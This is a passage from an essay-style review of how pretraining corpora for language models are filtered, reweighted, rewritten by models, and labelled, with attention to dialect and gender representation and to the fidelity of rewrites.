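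The argument also justifies training on much less false text than the web contains. A model can learn about the arson rumour from an article that quotes the posts and gives the police figures. A thousand copies of the posts would teach it nothing more about the rumour and would raise the share of training texts that assert it. A developer could reasonably keep the article and drop most of the copies, or train on the copies with a warning attached. Either way, a program has to distinguish the article from the posts, even though both contain the sentence about 183 arsonists.

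## Representativeness: what a corpus should represent and how filters change it

A developer who keeps one article about a rumour and drops a thousand copies of the rumour deliberately changes the proportions of the corpus. Most filters also change proportions, usually unintentionally, and critics then complain that the corpus is no longer representative. The complaint is incomplete until someone specifies which population the corpus should represent.

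There are at least five candidates. Suppose that some of a country's people speak a dialect called Hill English (the dialect and all the figures are invented):

| Population | What the corpus should match | Share of Hill English |
|---|---|---|
| The web as crawled | Pages that a crawler can reach | 5% |
| All written language | Also books, letters and private messages | 8% |
| All speakers | Everyone's language, each person counting equally | 12% |
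| Expected users | The patients of a regional health service that is building a chatbot | 30% |
| The state of knowledge | What research has established | No particular share |

A corpus with 5% Hill English matches the dialect's share of the web, but that is less than half its share of speakers and a sixth of its share among the patients. The last target doesn't require any particular share, because a medical finding is equally true in any dialect. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data that are representative enough for a system's intended purpose, which is closest to the target of matching the patients.

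### What statisticians and politicians mean by the word

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced how the word "representativeness" acquired several meanings. The most familiar is a proportionate match, so that a dialect with 12% of the speakers gets 12% of the sample. Others use the word to mean coverage, or enough examples of every group for a model to work well for all of them. These two meanings conflict if 12% is too little for the model to learn the dialect, because coverage then requires a larger share. Some researchers ask for equal shares for every group.

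A political representative stands for other people, but may be chosen for reasons other than resembling them. Chasalow and Levy give the example of American crop reports. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement who could estimate the local harvest, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were supposed to be better judges than their neighbours. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. Whether those farms were like the rest then mattered, and the department eventually turned to random sampling.

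Developers who favour Wikipedia choose its writers for their reliability. That makes sense if the corpus should represent the state of knowledge, but Wikipedia is a poor guide to how most people write.

No corpus can match a population in every respect. Anders Kiaer, the statistician who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. But a perfect sample would have to match the population on every combination of properties, such as old women from the hills who write about football. Thirty yes-or-no properties give more than a billion combinations, so somebody has to decide which properties the corpus should match.

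Deciding what a corpus should represent can leave people out. *Middletown*, a famous 1929 study, sought a town as representative as possible of American life. It chose Muncie, Indiana, partly because the town had few black and foreign-born residents, and then excluded black residents from its results.

### Gaps that no filter caused

The web falls short of most of these targets before anyone filters it. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, reports an anonymous reviewer's objection that training sets are now so large that they are no longer samples but the whole "data universe". She replies that people have unequal access to technology and unequal means of defending their privacy and copyright, and that platforms such as Facebook keep huge amounts of text where crawlers can't reach it. Most speech is never written down. A larger crawl of the open web would have the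 same gaps.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of whose websites appear in Common Crawl. The researchers collected 10.3 million sites that had a page describing their creator, and could link 63% of them to a country. Most of those were from the United States or the United Kingdom, although India came third. The researchers had kept only pages that a program recognised as probably English, which explains part of the imbalance, but they had not yet applied any quality filter.

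The people mentioned on the web are also an uneven selection. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for named people in samples from an August 2024 crawl and found about 128,000 mentions per sample, of which only 21% were of women. They could count only people listed in Wikidata, a public database that contains more men than women, so the share across the whole web may differ. Still, a filter that kept the proportions in such a sample unchanged would leave women at 21% of these mentions.

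### How small differences add up

Filters can widen a gap in representation considerably. Suppose that the pool has 1,000 documents and that 50 of them, or 5%, are in Hill English. If a filter keeps 40% of those and 80% of the rest, 20 Hill English documents and 760 others remain, and the dialect's share falls to 20 / 780, or 2.6%.

The strictness of the filter makes no difference to this result. A filter that kept 10% of the Hill English documents and 20% of the rest would also leave 2.6%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If *b* is the dialect's original share and *k* is that ratio, its share after *n* such filters is

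*bk*ⁿ / (*bk*ⁿ + 1 − *b*).

| Number of filters | Share if *k* = 0.8 | Share if *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.65% |

Three mildly biased filters distort a corpus as much as one strongly biased filter, yet a developer who tested the three separately might find each acceptable. The formula assumes that each filter treats the remaining documents as unequally as the first one did. If all three would remove the same pages, the second and third have little left to remove, and the share stays close to its value after the first.

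### African American Language in twelve corpora

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Many African Americans speak it, though not all do, and some other people do as well. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched for it in 12 open training corpora. They used a classifier trained on tweets and counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely label. For the largest corpora they examined samples. These are some of the results:

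| Corpus | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is a lightly filtered pool, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages with a high educational score. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is 200 times the figure for FineWeb-Edu, but it is uncertain. The stated margin of error is 0.09 percentage points either way, and dividing the number of labelled documents by the reported sample size gives 0.39% instead of 0.18%.

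FineWeb is a better comparison, since FineWeb-Edu is a selection from it. These documents' share of FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of their share of FineWeb, roughly the drop that five successive filters would produce if each kept them at half the rate of other documents. C4's word blocklist had a smaller effect. It reduced the number of labelled documents from 447,032 to 280,604, keeping 63% of them compared with 92% of all documents, which gives a *k* of about 0.68.

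Deas and colleagues conclude that African American Language is underrepresented in every corpus compared with the population of the United States. This is almost certainly true if a corpus should represent all speakers, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from filtering. The same person may speak African American Language at home and write a job application in mainstream English, so even a complete, unfiltered crawl would probably contain much less of the variety than the number of its speakers suggests.

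The researchers took 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier had labelled African American Language with a probability of at least 80%, and an equal number labelled White Mainstream English at the same threshold. They ran both groups through 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen gave the mainstream texts higher scores on average. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference set.

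The direction is consistent, but the size of the effect is unclear from this test, because a difference in average scores doesn't determine how many documents fall below a given threshold. The mainstream texts were also about 50% longer, and Gururangan and colleagues found that longer articles score higher on one such filter regardless of dialect.

A second experiment compared African American Language in transcripts of real conversations, tweets and song lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the transcripts. Such transcripts are rare on the web, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects the share of African American Language in a corpus more than the choice of filter does.

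### An audit with the same difficulty as the filters

All these counts depend on the classifier that recognises the dialect. To check it, Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language, all with some training in linguistics, to read 1,054 texts it had picked out from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 50% and 60%. They found them in only 23% of the texts with a probability above 90%, where the classifier should have been most reliable.

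Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. A rapper's name in a tweet may be a clue to how the writer speaks, but on a web page it may belong to a list of ringtones. The classifier even picked out a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

These errors weaken the test of the 16 filters, which used only texts with a probability of at least 80%. In C4, the native speakers found no features of the variety in about seven out of ten such texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some filters may have correctly given low scores to lists of search terms. Nobody checked the documents that the classifier did not select, so the true share of African American Language could be lower or higher than the share in the table.

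A corpus can contain genuine examples of a language variety and still misrepresent it. The speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be by a human, and others came from companies imitating the variety on social media. About 12% of the documents that the classifier picked out from C4 shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are a real use of the language, but a model trained on little else would poorly represent how its speakers talk.

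The speakers also judged whether texts reinforced a stereotype of the variety or the people who speak it. The reported share for C4 is 24.5%, but the speakers agreed with each other no better than chance (a kappa of −0.02). Each pair of raters had only about 14 texts in common for this question, so the agreement figure is unreliable. The researchers gave no detailed definition because they wanted the speakers' own views. This is a good way to learn that views differ, but it also means that three other speakers might have produced a very different percentage.

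### Gender, origin and region

Stranisci and Hardmeier avoided the problem of recognising a dialect by counting named people, whose gender and origin they could look up. They applied seven filters to their samples and recorded how many mentions each one removed. Combining their four groups into men and women gives the following figures:

| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Women's share afterwards |
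|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21.5% |
| C4 word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check (a toxicity classifier) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 21.5% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Resemblance to pages shared on Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

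They conclude that harm filters systematically make the underrepresentation of women worse. These filters did lower women's share of mentions, but by at most 0.3 percentage points, in a sample where nearly four out of five mentions were of men before filtering. The two quality filters raised women's share, the stricter one by more than three percentage points.

The average effect is small, but the filters affected women in some occupations more. Among Western women, the harm filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, although this was not one of the five most common occupations before filtering. Among women from former colonies and the minorities associated with them, mentions of models were among those removed most often. The effect of origin depended on the filter. The C4 word list removed a smaller share of these "post-colonial" mentions than of Western ones, while Hatebase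 removed a larger share.

The method also measures whom a text mentions rather than who wrote it. It counts a man's page about a female politician as a mention of a woman, but doesn't count a woman's anonymous diary. It also doesn't cover words for groups, such as "gay", which harm filters flag too readily.

Lucy and colleagues came closer to the writers. They used what the creators of websites said about themselves, took another page from each site, and ran ten filters that developers had used for earlier language models. One was a set of rules about length, repetition, symbols and common words from Gopher, a model by DeepMind. These are the extremes of what the rules removed:

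| Grouped by | Least removed | Most removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Creator's role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Topic affected whether pages survived filtering far more than region did. Fashion pages survived at about two thirds of the rate of legal pages, while pages from Eastern Asia survived at 93% of the rate of those from Northern Europe. In the school newspapers that Gururangan and colleagues studied, topic also mattered more than where the writers lived. When Lucy and colleagues read some of the pages from heavily filtered topics, they found product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures. Rules about text are poorly suited to pages that rely on pictures, such as a jewellery designer's portfolio.

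Filtering topics differently still affects people, because jewellery designers and lawyers are different groups. But if a filter removes many of one group's pages, the developer needs to know whether the cause is the group itself, its subject or the form of its pages, since each has a different remedy. Lucy and colleagues did not examine race or gender, which fewer creators state and a program could easily misidentify.

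### Mirroring language or choosing a corpus

Rogers describes a dispute about what developers should do with such findings. For one side, Rogers quotes the linguist and computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who argues that for some purposes "a model of language use should reflect how the language is actually being used". For example, a historian measuring racism in a period's newspapers can't use a corpus with the racist articles removed. Goldberg also suggests that a model could learn from hateful text what to keep out of its answers.

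The case for mirroring language goes beyond research. A developer who removes what seems undesirable imposes one group's values on everyone who uses the model, and Rogers accepts that this is a real danger. Skin colour, for example, is a basis for discrimination in both India and the United States, but it is tied to caste and class in India and to race in the United States, so a correction designed for one country may make little sense in the other. Mirroring at least gives the developer a standard that doesn't depend on personal opinion. If 12% of a population speaks Hill English but only 3% of the corpus is in Hill English, the corpus contains too little of it by that standard.

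On the other side, Rogers argues that developers choose what their corpora represent whether they intend to or not. Developers who use whatever a crawler finds give more weight to people who publish on the open web. She contrasts such collections with the British National Corpus, whose makers planned which kinds of writing and speech to include, documented the speakers and negotiated with publishers, though even that corpus represents only one country in one period.

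Natural proportions can also be wrong for the task. Rogers points out that most everyday questions are about things like the time and the weather, so a faithful sample of them would be poor training for a system that should answer difficult questions. A corpus also consists entirely of past text, and a faithful record of the past may be a bad basis for the future. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s charged black customers the usual price for two thirds of the usual benefit, citing mortality figures from the years after slavery. Campaigners replied that mortality rates could change and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the figures.

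Rogers is right that collecting a corpus always involves choices, but that doesn't make all choices equally arbitrary. Early statisticians valued random selection because it left no room for the investigator's preferences, and a developer who takes every tenth page at random has less influence on the content than one who removes pages about a disputed subject. But a web crawl isn't a random sample of speakers. Nobody knows the probability that a given person's words end up in it, so a developer who doesn't filter it avoids adding a personal bias but keeps the crawl's existing bias, whose size is unknown.

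Both positions require developers to say whose language their corpus represents. Someone who wants to mirror language must then check that the corpus matches it. Rogers also asks developers to document the kinds of text in their data, and she accepts both faithful and deliberately altered corpora as long as the choice is explicit. The positions still differ on what to do when the documentation reveals a gap. Both depend on measurements like those of African American Language, where the classifier was wrong more than half the time.

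### Thresholds, quotas and weights

A developer can try to keep the benefits of filtering without changing the proportions of groups, most simply by setting a separate threshold for each group. If a filter keeps the best 20% of Hill English documents and the best 20% of the rest, the dialect's share stays at 5%, however low its scores are. Ettinger and colleagues did something similar in Olmo 3 when they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic.

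Developers already use separate thresholds for languages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained models with a billion parameters on filtered text in several languages. In French, keeping the best 15% of the text gave an average benchmark score of 42.1, compared with 40.6 for the best 10%. In Arabic, which has less text, keeping 56% gave 37.6, while keeping 10% and repeating it ten times gave 37.0. Results varied by up to 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic depending on which training examples were randomly chosen for the classifier. The differences are therefore modest, but they suggest that a single rate for all languages would be a mistake. However, the researchers chose the rates for their effect on benchmarks, and the best rate for a benchmark may still remove most of a dialect.

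Equal retention rates can also leave a group with the wrong content. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, scored Romanian web pages for educational value on the same five-point scale as FineWeb-Edu. Pages about food had a similar share in Romanian and English before filtering. Filtering increased that share in Romanian and reduced it in English, and the Romanian selection was short of science and technology. The same rubric led to different selections because each language's classifier was trained on a different model's ratings.

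Quotas go further by setting a target share. Suppose the pool has a billion documents, 50 million of them in Hill English, and the developer wants Hill English to make up 12%, to match its share of speakers. Without repeating any documents, the developer could keep at most 417 million and would have to discard the other 583 million. Or it could keep everything and use each Hill English document about 2.6 times on average. A quota also controls only the property it is set for. George Gallup's early opinion polls set quotas for some groups and let interviewers find people to fill them. According to a historian whom Chasalow and Levy cite, the polls still reached too few women, immigrants, African Americans and people on low incomes.

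Reweighting corrects the proportions after filtering. If a filter kept Hill English at half the rate of everything else, the developer can count each surviving Hill English document twice, or eight times after three such filters. Survey statisticians do this routinely, and it works because they know each person's chance of entering the sample. Reweighting can't restore a kind of text that the filter removed entirely. If the filter removed every conversation in Hill English and kept the council minutes, doubling the minutes restores the dialect's 5% share of the corpus but none of its conversations.

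All three methods require the developer to know which documents belong to the group. This is fairly easy for languages, though Lucy and colleagues found that language filters can miss English from countries where it isn't the main language, partly because the filters treat each page as having only one language. Identifying dialects requires a classifier, and its errors weaken the correction more than one might expect.

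Suppose that a pool has a million documents, of which 50,000 are in Hill English. A quality filter keeps 10% of these and 20% of the others. The dialect classifier finds half of the Hill English documents, and 40% of those it flags really are in the dialect, which is close to what native speakers found for African American Language. Suppose also that its errors have nothing to do with the quality filter:

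| | In the pool | After the filter | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill English, flagged | 25,000 | 2,500 | 10% |
| Other documents, flagged by mistake | 37,500 | 7,500 | 20% |
| All flagged documents | 62,500 | 10,000 | 16% |
| All unflagged documents | 937,500 | 185,000 | 19.7% |

The developer can observe only the last two rows, and would estimate from them that the filter keeps Hill English at 81% of the rate of other text. The true figure is 50%. The developer would therefore give each flagged document a weight of 1.23 instead of 2. Much of that extra weight would go to documents that aren't in Hill English, and the half of Hill English documents that the classifier missed would get none. The dialect's share would rise from 2.6% to 2.8%, still well below the original 5%.

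The mistake can go the other way if the classifier's errors are related to the filter's decisions. For example, if the classifier mislabels lists of search terms as the dialect and the filter rightly removes them, the filter looks more biased than it is. The developer would then give extra weight to any lists that the filter missed.

A developer can avoid the classifier by using texts whose collectors recorded their origin, as the makers of the British National Corpus did. Deas and colleagues took the conversations in their experiment from such a collection, which contains interviews with African American speakers. Using such texts requires the speakers' consent, and they warn that adding more of a community's language without its involvement can threaten people's privacy. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a community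 may want a model to understand its language without imitating it.

Recorded collections are also very small. The conversations that Deas and colleagues used contain about 700,000 words. A developer would have to repeat them roughly 70,000 times for them to make up 5% of a trillion-word corpus.

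## Amending: rewriting a text instead of removing it

Rewriting changes the wording of a document, which filters, quotas and weights leave alone. A developer asks a language model to rewrite a document, for example by paraphrasing it in the style of Wikipedia, then trains on the output either in place of the original or alongside it. This way, a badly written page can still contribute its facts, and a page with one objectionable passage can stay in the corpus without that passage.

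There are four kinds of change, and each needs a stronger criterion than the one before:

| Kind of change | On the museum page | What must be true of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Delete the site's menu and cookie notice | Every remaining word was in the original, and nothing that matters is gone |
| Style | Turn the slogans and the note into even prose | It makes the same claims, with the same speakers, dates and degree of certainty |
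| Added context | Explain at the start that the doctor was an actor | The same, and the additions are true |
| Correction | Replace "gentle on the throat" | The old claim was wrong, the new one is right, and nobody needs the old one as a record |

A program can check most of the first criterion. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) describes two earlier systems, ProX and RefineX, that limit a model to fixed operations such as deleting and normalising text. Such a model can't invent a fact, though it can still delete the curator's note. In the paper's comparison, adding pages edited by ProX raised the average score of a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 22 tasks only slightly, from 35.4 to 35.7.

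### Rewriting for style

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a language model with 7 billion parameters rewrite passages from C4 in several styles, including Wikipedia-like prose and questions with answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because rewriting longer ones often lost information. A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 averaged 47.4% on eight general tests, and adding question-and-answer rewrites of the same text raised this to 49.4%. Doubling the amount of original text instead gave 47.3%, so adding the rewrites helped more than adding new pages.

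Nvidia applied the method on a much larger scale in *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion were rewritten. The team paraphrased low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise, and turned high-quality pages into summaries, lists of facts and questions with answers. Rewriting the low-quality pages raised a model's average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, although its MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1.

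Su and colleagues suggest that such drops may come from misinformation introduced by the rewriting. A one-point drop on one test is weak evidence for that, but they acknowledge that they never checked the rewrites for accuracy or fidelity. Their method could introduce errors because it cuts pages into short segments and rewrites each one separately. If the museum page were longer, the advertisement and the curator's note could end up in different segments, and the model would then rewrite Doctor Hale's claim without the correction in its input.

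In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens to compare instructions, rewriting models and source texts. They then released FinePhrase, 486 billion tokens of web pages rewritten as tables, tutorials, FAQs and mathematical word problems. A rewriting model with only 1.7 billion parameters produced it in about 14,700 GPU-hours. Maini, Seto and colleagues had needed about 25,000 GPU-hours on older processors to produce 85 billion tokens.

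Models trained on equal parts FinePhrase tables and educational web pages averaged 17.2 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for models trained on Li and colleagues' filtered corpus. The gains were largest on tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension, but the models trained on rewritten text did slightly worse on two tests of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data whose format matches the benchmarks.

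Their results also show that benchmark scores reveal little about fidelity. They checked 10,000 word problems from each of several rewriting models. SmolLM2, the model they chose for FinePhrase, got 57.3% of its equations right, and 23% of its problems contained no digits. Qwen 3 got 78.9% right and almost always included numbers. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites had an average benchmark score of 16.6 across the four formats, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in SmolLM2's outputs, since more than three quarters of Qwen 3's began with the same ten characters.

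Some of these formats are incompatible with fidelity to the source document. The instruction for word problems requires several steps of arithmetic based on the numbers in the document. The only number on the museum page is 1954, so a model that follows the instruction has to invent the others.

### Preserving meaning

The criterion for any rewrite is that it preserves meaning except where the developer intends a change. Suppose that a page makes a set of claims *C*, each with a speaker, a date and a degree of certainty, and that the developer wants to change only the claims in a smaller set *D*. The rewrite should then contain every claim in *C* outside *D*, the new versions of those in *D*, and nothing else. A style change has an empty *D*, but it can still go wrong in several ways:

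| On the museum page | In an invented rewrite | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor Hale calls Larkfields gentle on the throat | Larkfield cigarettes are gentle on the throat | The speaker is gone, so the page now makes the claim itself |
| "We know of no such tests" | No such tests ever took place | The hedge is gone |
| Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1954 | Studies link smoking to lung cancer | The date is gone, and with it the point that the company could have known |
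| The man in the white coat was an actor | He was an actor from Chicago | Chicago is an invention |

Losing the date would damage the 2008 guideline on bed rest the most. A rewrite could turn "In 2008 the society recommended five days in bed", which will always be true, into "the society recommends five days in bed", which has been false since 2018.

FinePhrase contains an example of a lost distinction. One sample page is about the architect Paul Revere Williams, who died in 1980. The table rewritten from it lists Ellen DeGeneres among his "notable clients", and the tutorial rewritten from it also calls her a client, but she was born in 1958 and was a teenager when he retired. The answer printed below the table mentions only people who "used and appreciated" his designs in their homes. The original page probably distinguished the people who hired Williams from those who later bought his houses.

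Checking whether a rewrite is faithful should be easier than checking whether it is true, because the original is always available for comparison. But similarity measures that take little compute mainly detect differences in subject and vocabulary. Maini, Seto and colleagues compared 1,000 rewrites with their originals by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists were. The rewrites were closer to their originals than two halves of the same passage were to each other. That rules out a change of subject, but the test would miss all four errors in the table.

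Yu and Xiong built fidelity into the training of the rewriting model. For each rewrite, the model receives a reward of

3 × (*Q*new − *Q*old) + *S* + *F* + *L*,

where *Q* is a quality score from another language model. *S* is 1 if a measure of similarity in meaning, BERTScore, is at least 0.65. *F* is 1 if the format stays the same, and *L* is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the original. Each of the three is otherwise 0.

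Under this formula, a rewrite that raises quality by two points but fails all three fidelity tests scores 6, the same as one that raises quality by one point and passes all three. The length test also has no lower limit, so a rewrite that drops the curator's note would pass it.

The training worked fairly well. Yu and Xiong examined 30,000 documents and found that the rewrites supported 95% of the originals' key points, with far fewer omissions than two methods that rely on instructions alone. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also found that instructions were not enough. Its measure of success fell from 79% to 39% without reward-based training.

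Still, if a page has 20 key points and losses are independent, only 36% of rewrites at that rate would keep them all. The count also covers only points in the original, so it can't detect an addition such as Chicago.

Removing the three fidelity rewards lowered the average score of Yu and Xiong's small model from 21.7 to 19.5, only slightly above the 18.9 it reached without rewritten text. This seems to conflict with the success of the inaccurate word problems. But the fidelity rewards also stop the rewriting model from giving every page the same format and length, so the benefit may come from variety rather than accuracy, which would fit both results. If so, tuning a rewriting model for benchmark scores will not reliably make its rewrites accurate.

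### Dialect and voice

A paraphrase can keep every fact and still lose what made a text worth having. "Marshie born, marshie bred, and I wouldn't live anywhere else" might become "The writer was born and raised in the Marsh and prefers to live there." This version loses the writer's pride and the evidence that people from the Marsh call themselves Marshies.

Across a corpus, this changes proportions much as a filter does, even though no rule removes any documents. If 5% of a corpus is in Hill English and a model adds a standard English paraphrase of equal length for every page, the dialect's share falls to 2.5%. If the paraphrases replace the originals, its share falls to zero.

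Maini, Seto and colleagues found that models trained only on rewrites became worse at predicting several kinds of human writing, including old books and posts on the forum Hacker News. They attribute this to the rewrites being too clean, and recommend mixing in an equal amount of original text so that the model can also handle typing errors. Their measurements concern noise and formatting more than dialect, but an instruction to write like Wikipedia also affects dialect. Mixing reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it, as the 2.5% shows.

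### Adding context to harmful text

A developer can also ask for a rewrite that explains why a text is harmful. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the mildly to moderately harmful ones as lessons, podcasts and similar formats. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those conversations into moral lessons.

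They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections and gave each the same safety training afterwards. Then they trained the models briefly on school mathematics, which tends to undo safety training, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
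| Harmless pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing every harmful page made the model less safe, which is consistent with Li, Chen and colleagues' argument for keeping some toxic text. Rewriting helped, but most of the improvement came from the refusals and moral lessons. These teach a model how to respond to a request, so the improvement they produced isn't evidence that the rewritten pages preserve what the originals recorded.

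The paper's example gives reason for doubt. The original page describes a postcard of three Black victims of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a postcard "from a long time ago" that showed "some people hanging from trees". The parent explains that lynchings were painful and often connected to racism. The printed part of the conversation leaves out the year, the city, the number of victims and the fact that people bought such cards as souvenirs, which is arguably the most important detail for understanding the period.

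Maini, Goyal and colleagues wanted each sentence to be safe when read in isolation. The rule is clear, and a classifier could enforce it sentence by sentence. But it makes it almost impossible to quote a misleading claim faithfully, because a sentence like "Larkfield cigarettes are gentle on the throat" misleads without the sentences around it. The rule therefore conflicts with the criterion of preserved meaning on pages that quote a claim in order to reject it.

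### Correcting content

Correcting a text requires everything the other changes require, plus a decision about what is true. On the museum page, a model might replace Doctor Hale's claim with "Larkfield cigarettes irritate the throat." That is better medical information, but it makes the page less accurate as history. The 1954 advertisement would now contain a warning about its own product, the page would no longer record that a company used a false doctor to make a false claim, and the curator's objection would refer to a claim that is no longer there.

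A developer could tell the model to correct only what a page asserts and to leave quotations alone. The model would then have to distinguish asserting a claim from mentioning it, and current knowledge from a record of past belief, and these same distinctions make truth filters hard to specify.

A rewriting model may also correct a text without being asked to. In Maini, Seto and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 34.1% for one trained on the original text. They suggest that the rewriting model corrected misconceptions as it paraphrased. If so, it changed some of the content as well as the style, and the researchers' similarity check didn't reveal this.

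Much of the gain probably came from practice with questions rather than from silent correction. In a smaller experiment, they found that question-and-answer rewrites led to a score of 43.0% and Wikipedia-style rewrites to 36.3%. The same model wrote both, so silent correction should have helped both.

### The proposal to rewrite human knowledge

On 20 June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, announced on X that the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". The company would then retrain Grok on the result. Ngo's *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge* (2025) reports his complaint that there was "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports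 that he also asked users of X for "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true.

The case for the plan is partly sound. Web text contains many errors, and experiments show that models learn falsehoods planted in their training data. Some true statements are also rare because people avoid them, so a corpus that mirrors the web will contain too few of them. Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025) notes that Musk has long accused rival chatbots of ideological bias, and Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all four corpora they examined.

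Critics of Musk's plan objected mainly to who would decide what counts as an error. The AI researcher Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Particle.news' *Elon Musk Plans AI-Driven Rewrite of Human Knowledge*. Atlanta Black Star's *Embarrassed Elon Musk Vows to Rewrite the Entire Corpus of Human Knowledge* (2025) pointed out that Grok had repeatedly contradicted Musk in public, and called the plan his revenge. That is a reason to distrust his corrections, but it doesn't show that the method would fail if someone else used it.

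A stronger objection, which applies whoever owns the model, is that rewriting does more damage than filtering when the model is wrong. In the example of a language model that rates documents by its own knowledge, filtering cut the share of correct documents from 70% to 21% wherever the model's answer was wrong. If the model instead rewrites 90% of the documents that contradict its answer, the share falls to 7%. When the model's answer is correct, rewriting raises the share to 97%. For a model that is correct on nine questions out of ten, the average is 88% with either method, so comparing averages would not reveal the greater damage on the tenth question.

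Retraining on the output then removes most of the evidence that could have exposed the mistake. The plan would need a reference that doesn't depend on Grok, such as human-checked sources, but the announcement didn't name one. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. This project is more modest in that readers can compare its articles with Wikipedia and the sources.

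### What rewriting solves and what it passes on

Rewriting does remove the choice between keeping a whole page and losing it. A page no longer has to disappear because its slogans are in capitals or its sentences are incomplete. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, and the average benchmark score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. In Yu and Xiong's experiment, almost two thirds of the rewrites that passed a quality filter came from pages that the same filter would have rejected. (Some of that increase may be cosmetic, since a more polished style can raise a quality score by itself.)

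Rewriting a text still requires deciding whether a page endorses a claim or reports it, whether an old guideline is an error to correct or a record to keep, and whose way of writing counts as good English. A rewriting model makes these decisions in every sentence, rather than once per document as a filter does, and it is usually guided by a few lines of instructions that don't mention them.

Mistakes in rewriting are also harder to find than mistakes in filtering. A page that a filter wrongly removed still exists unchanged in Common Crawl, and a developer can recover it by changing the rule. A badly rewritten page stays in the corpus as fluent text, with nothing to mark a missing date or an invented city. Finding the error requires the original, so a developer who replaces pages should at least store a link from each rewrite to its source.

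## Qualifying: keeping a text and labelling it

A developer can label the museum page without changing its wording. In Olmo 3, labels only determined how often a document appeared in training. Conditional training puts the label, such as "Advertisement, 1954; health claims false", into the training text, so the model can learn what kind of text follows which label.

### How a label enters training

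For a document with the tokens *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, ordinary pretraining minimises

−Σ log *p*(*d*ₜ | *d*₁ … *d*ₜ₋₁).

Conditional training places a label *c* before the document and minimises

−Σ log *p*(*d*ₜ | *c*, *d*₁ … *d*ₜ₋₁).

The sum still covers only the document's tokens, so the model uses the label without having to predict it. (Some developers also train the model to predict the label, which adds −log *p*(*c*).)

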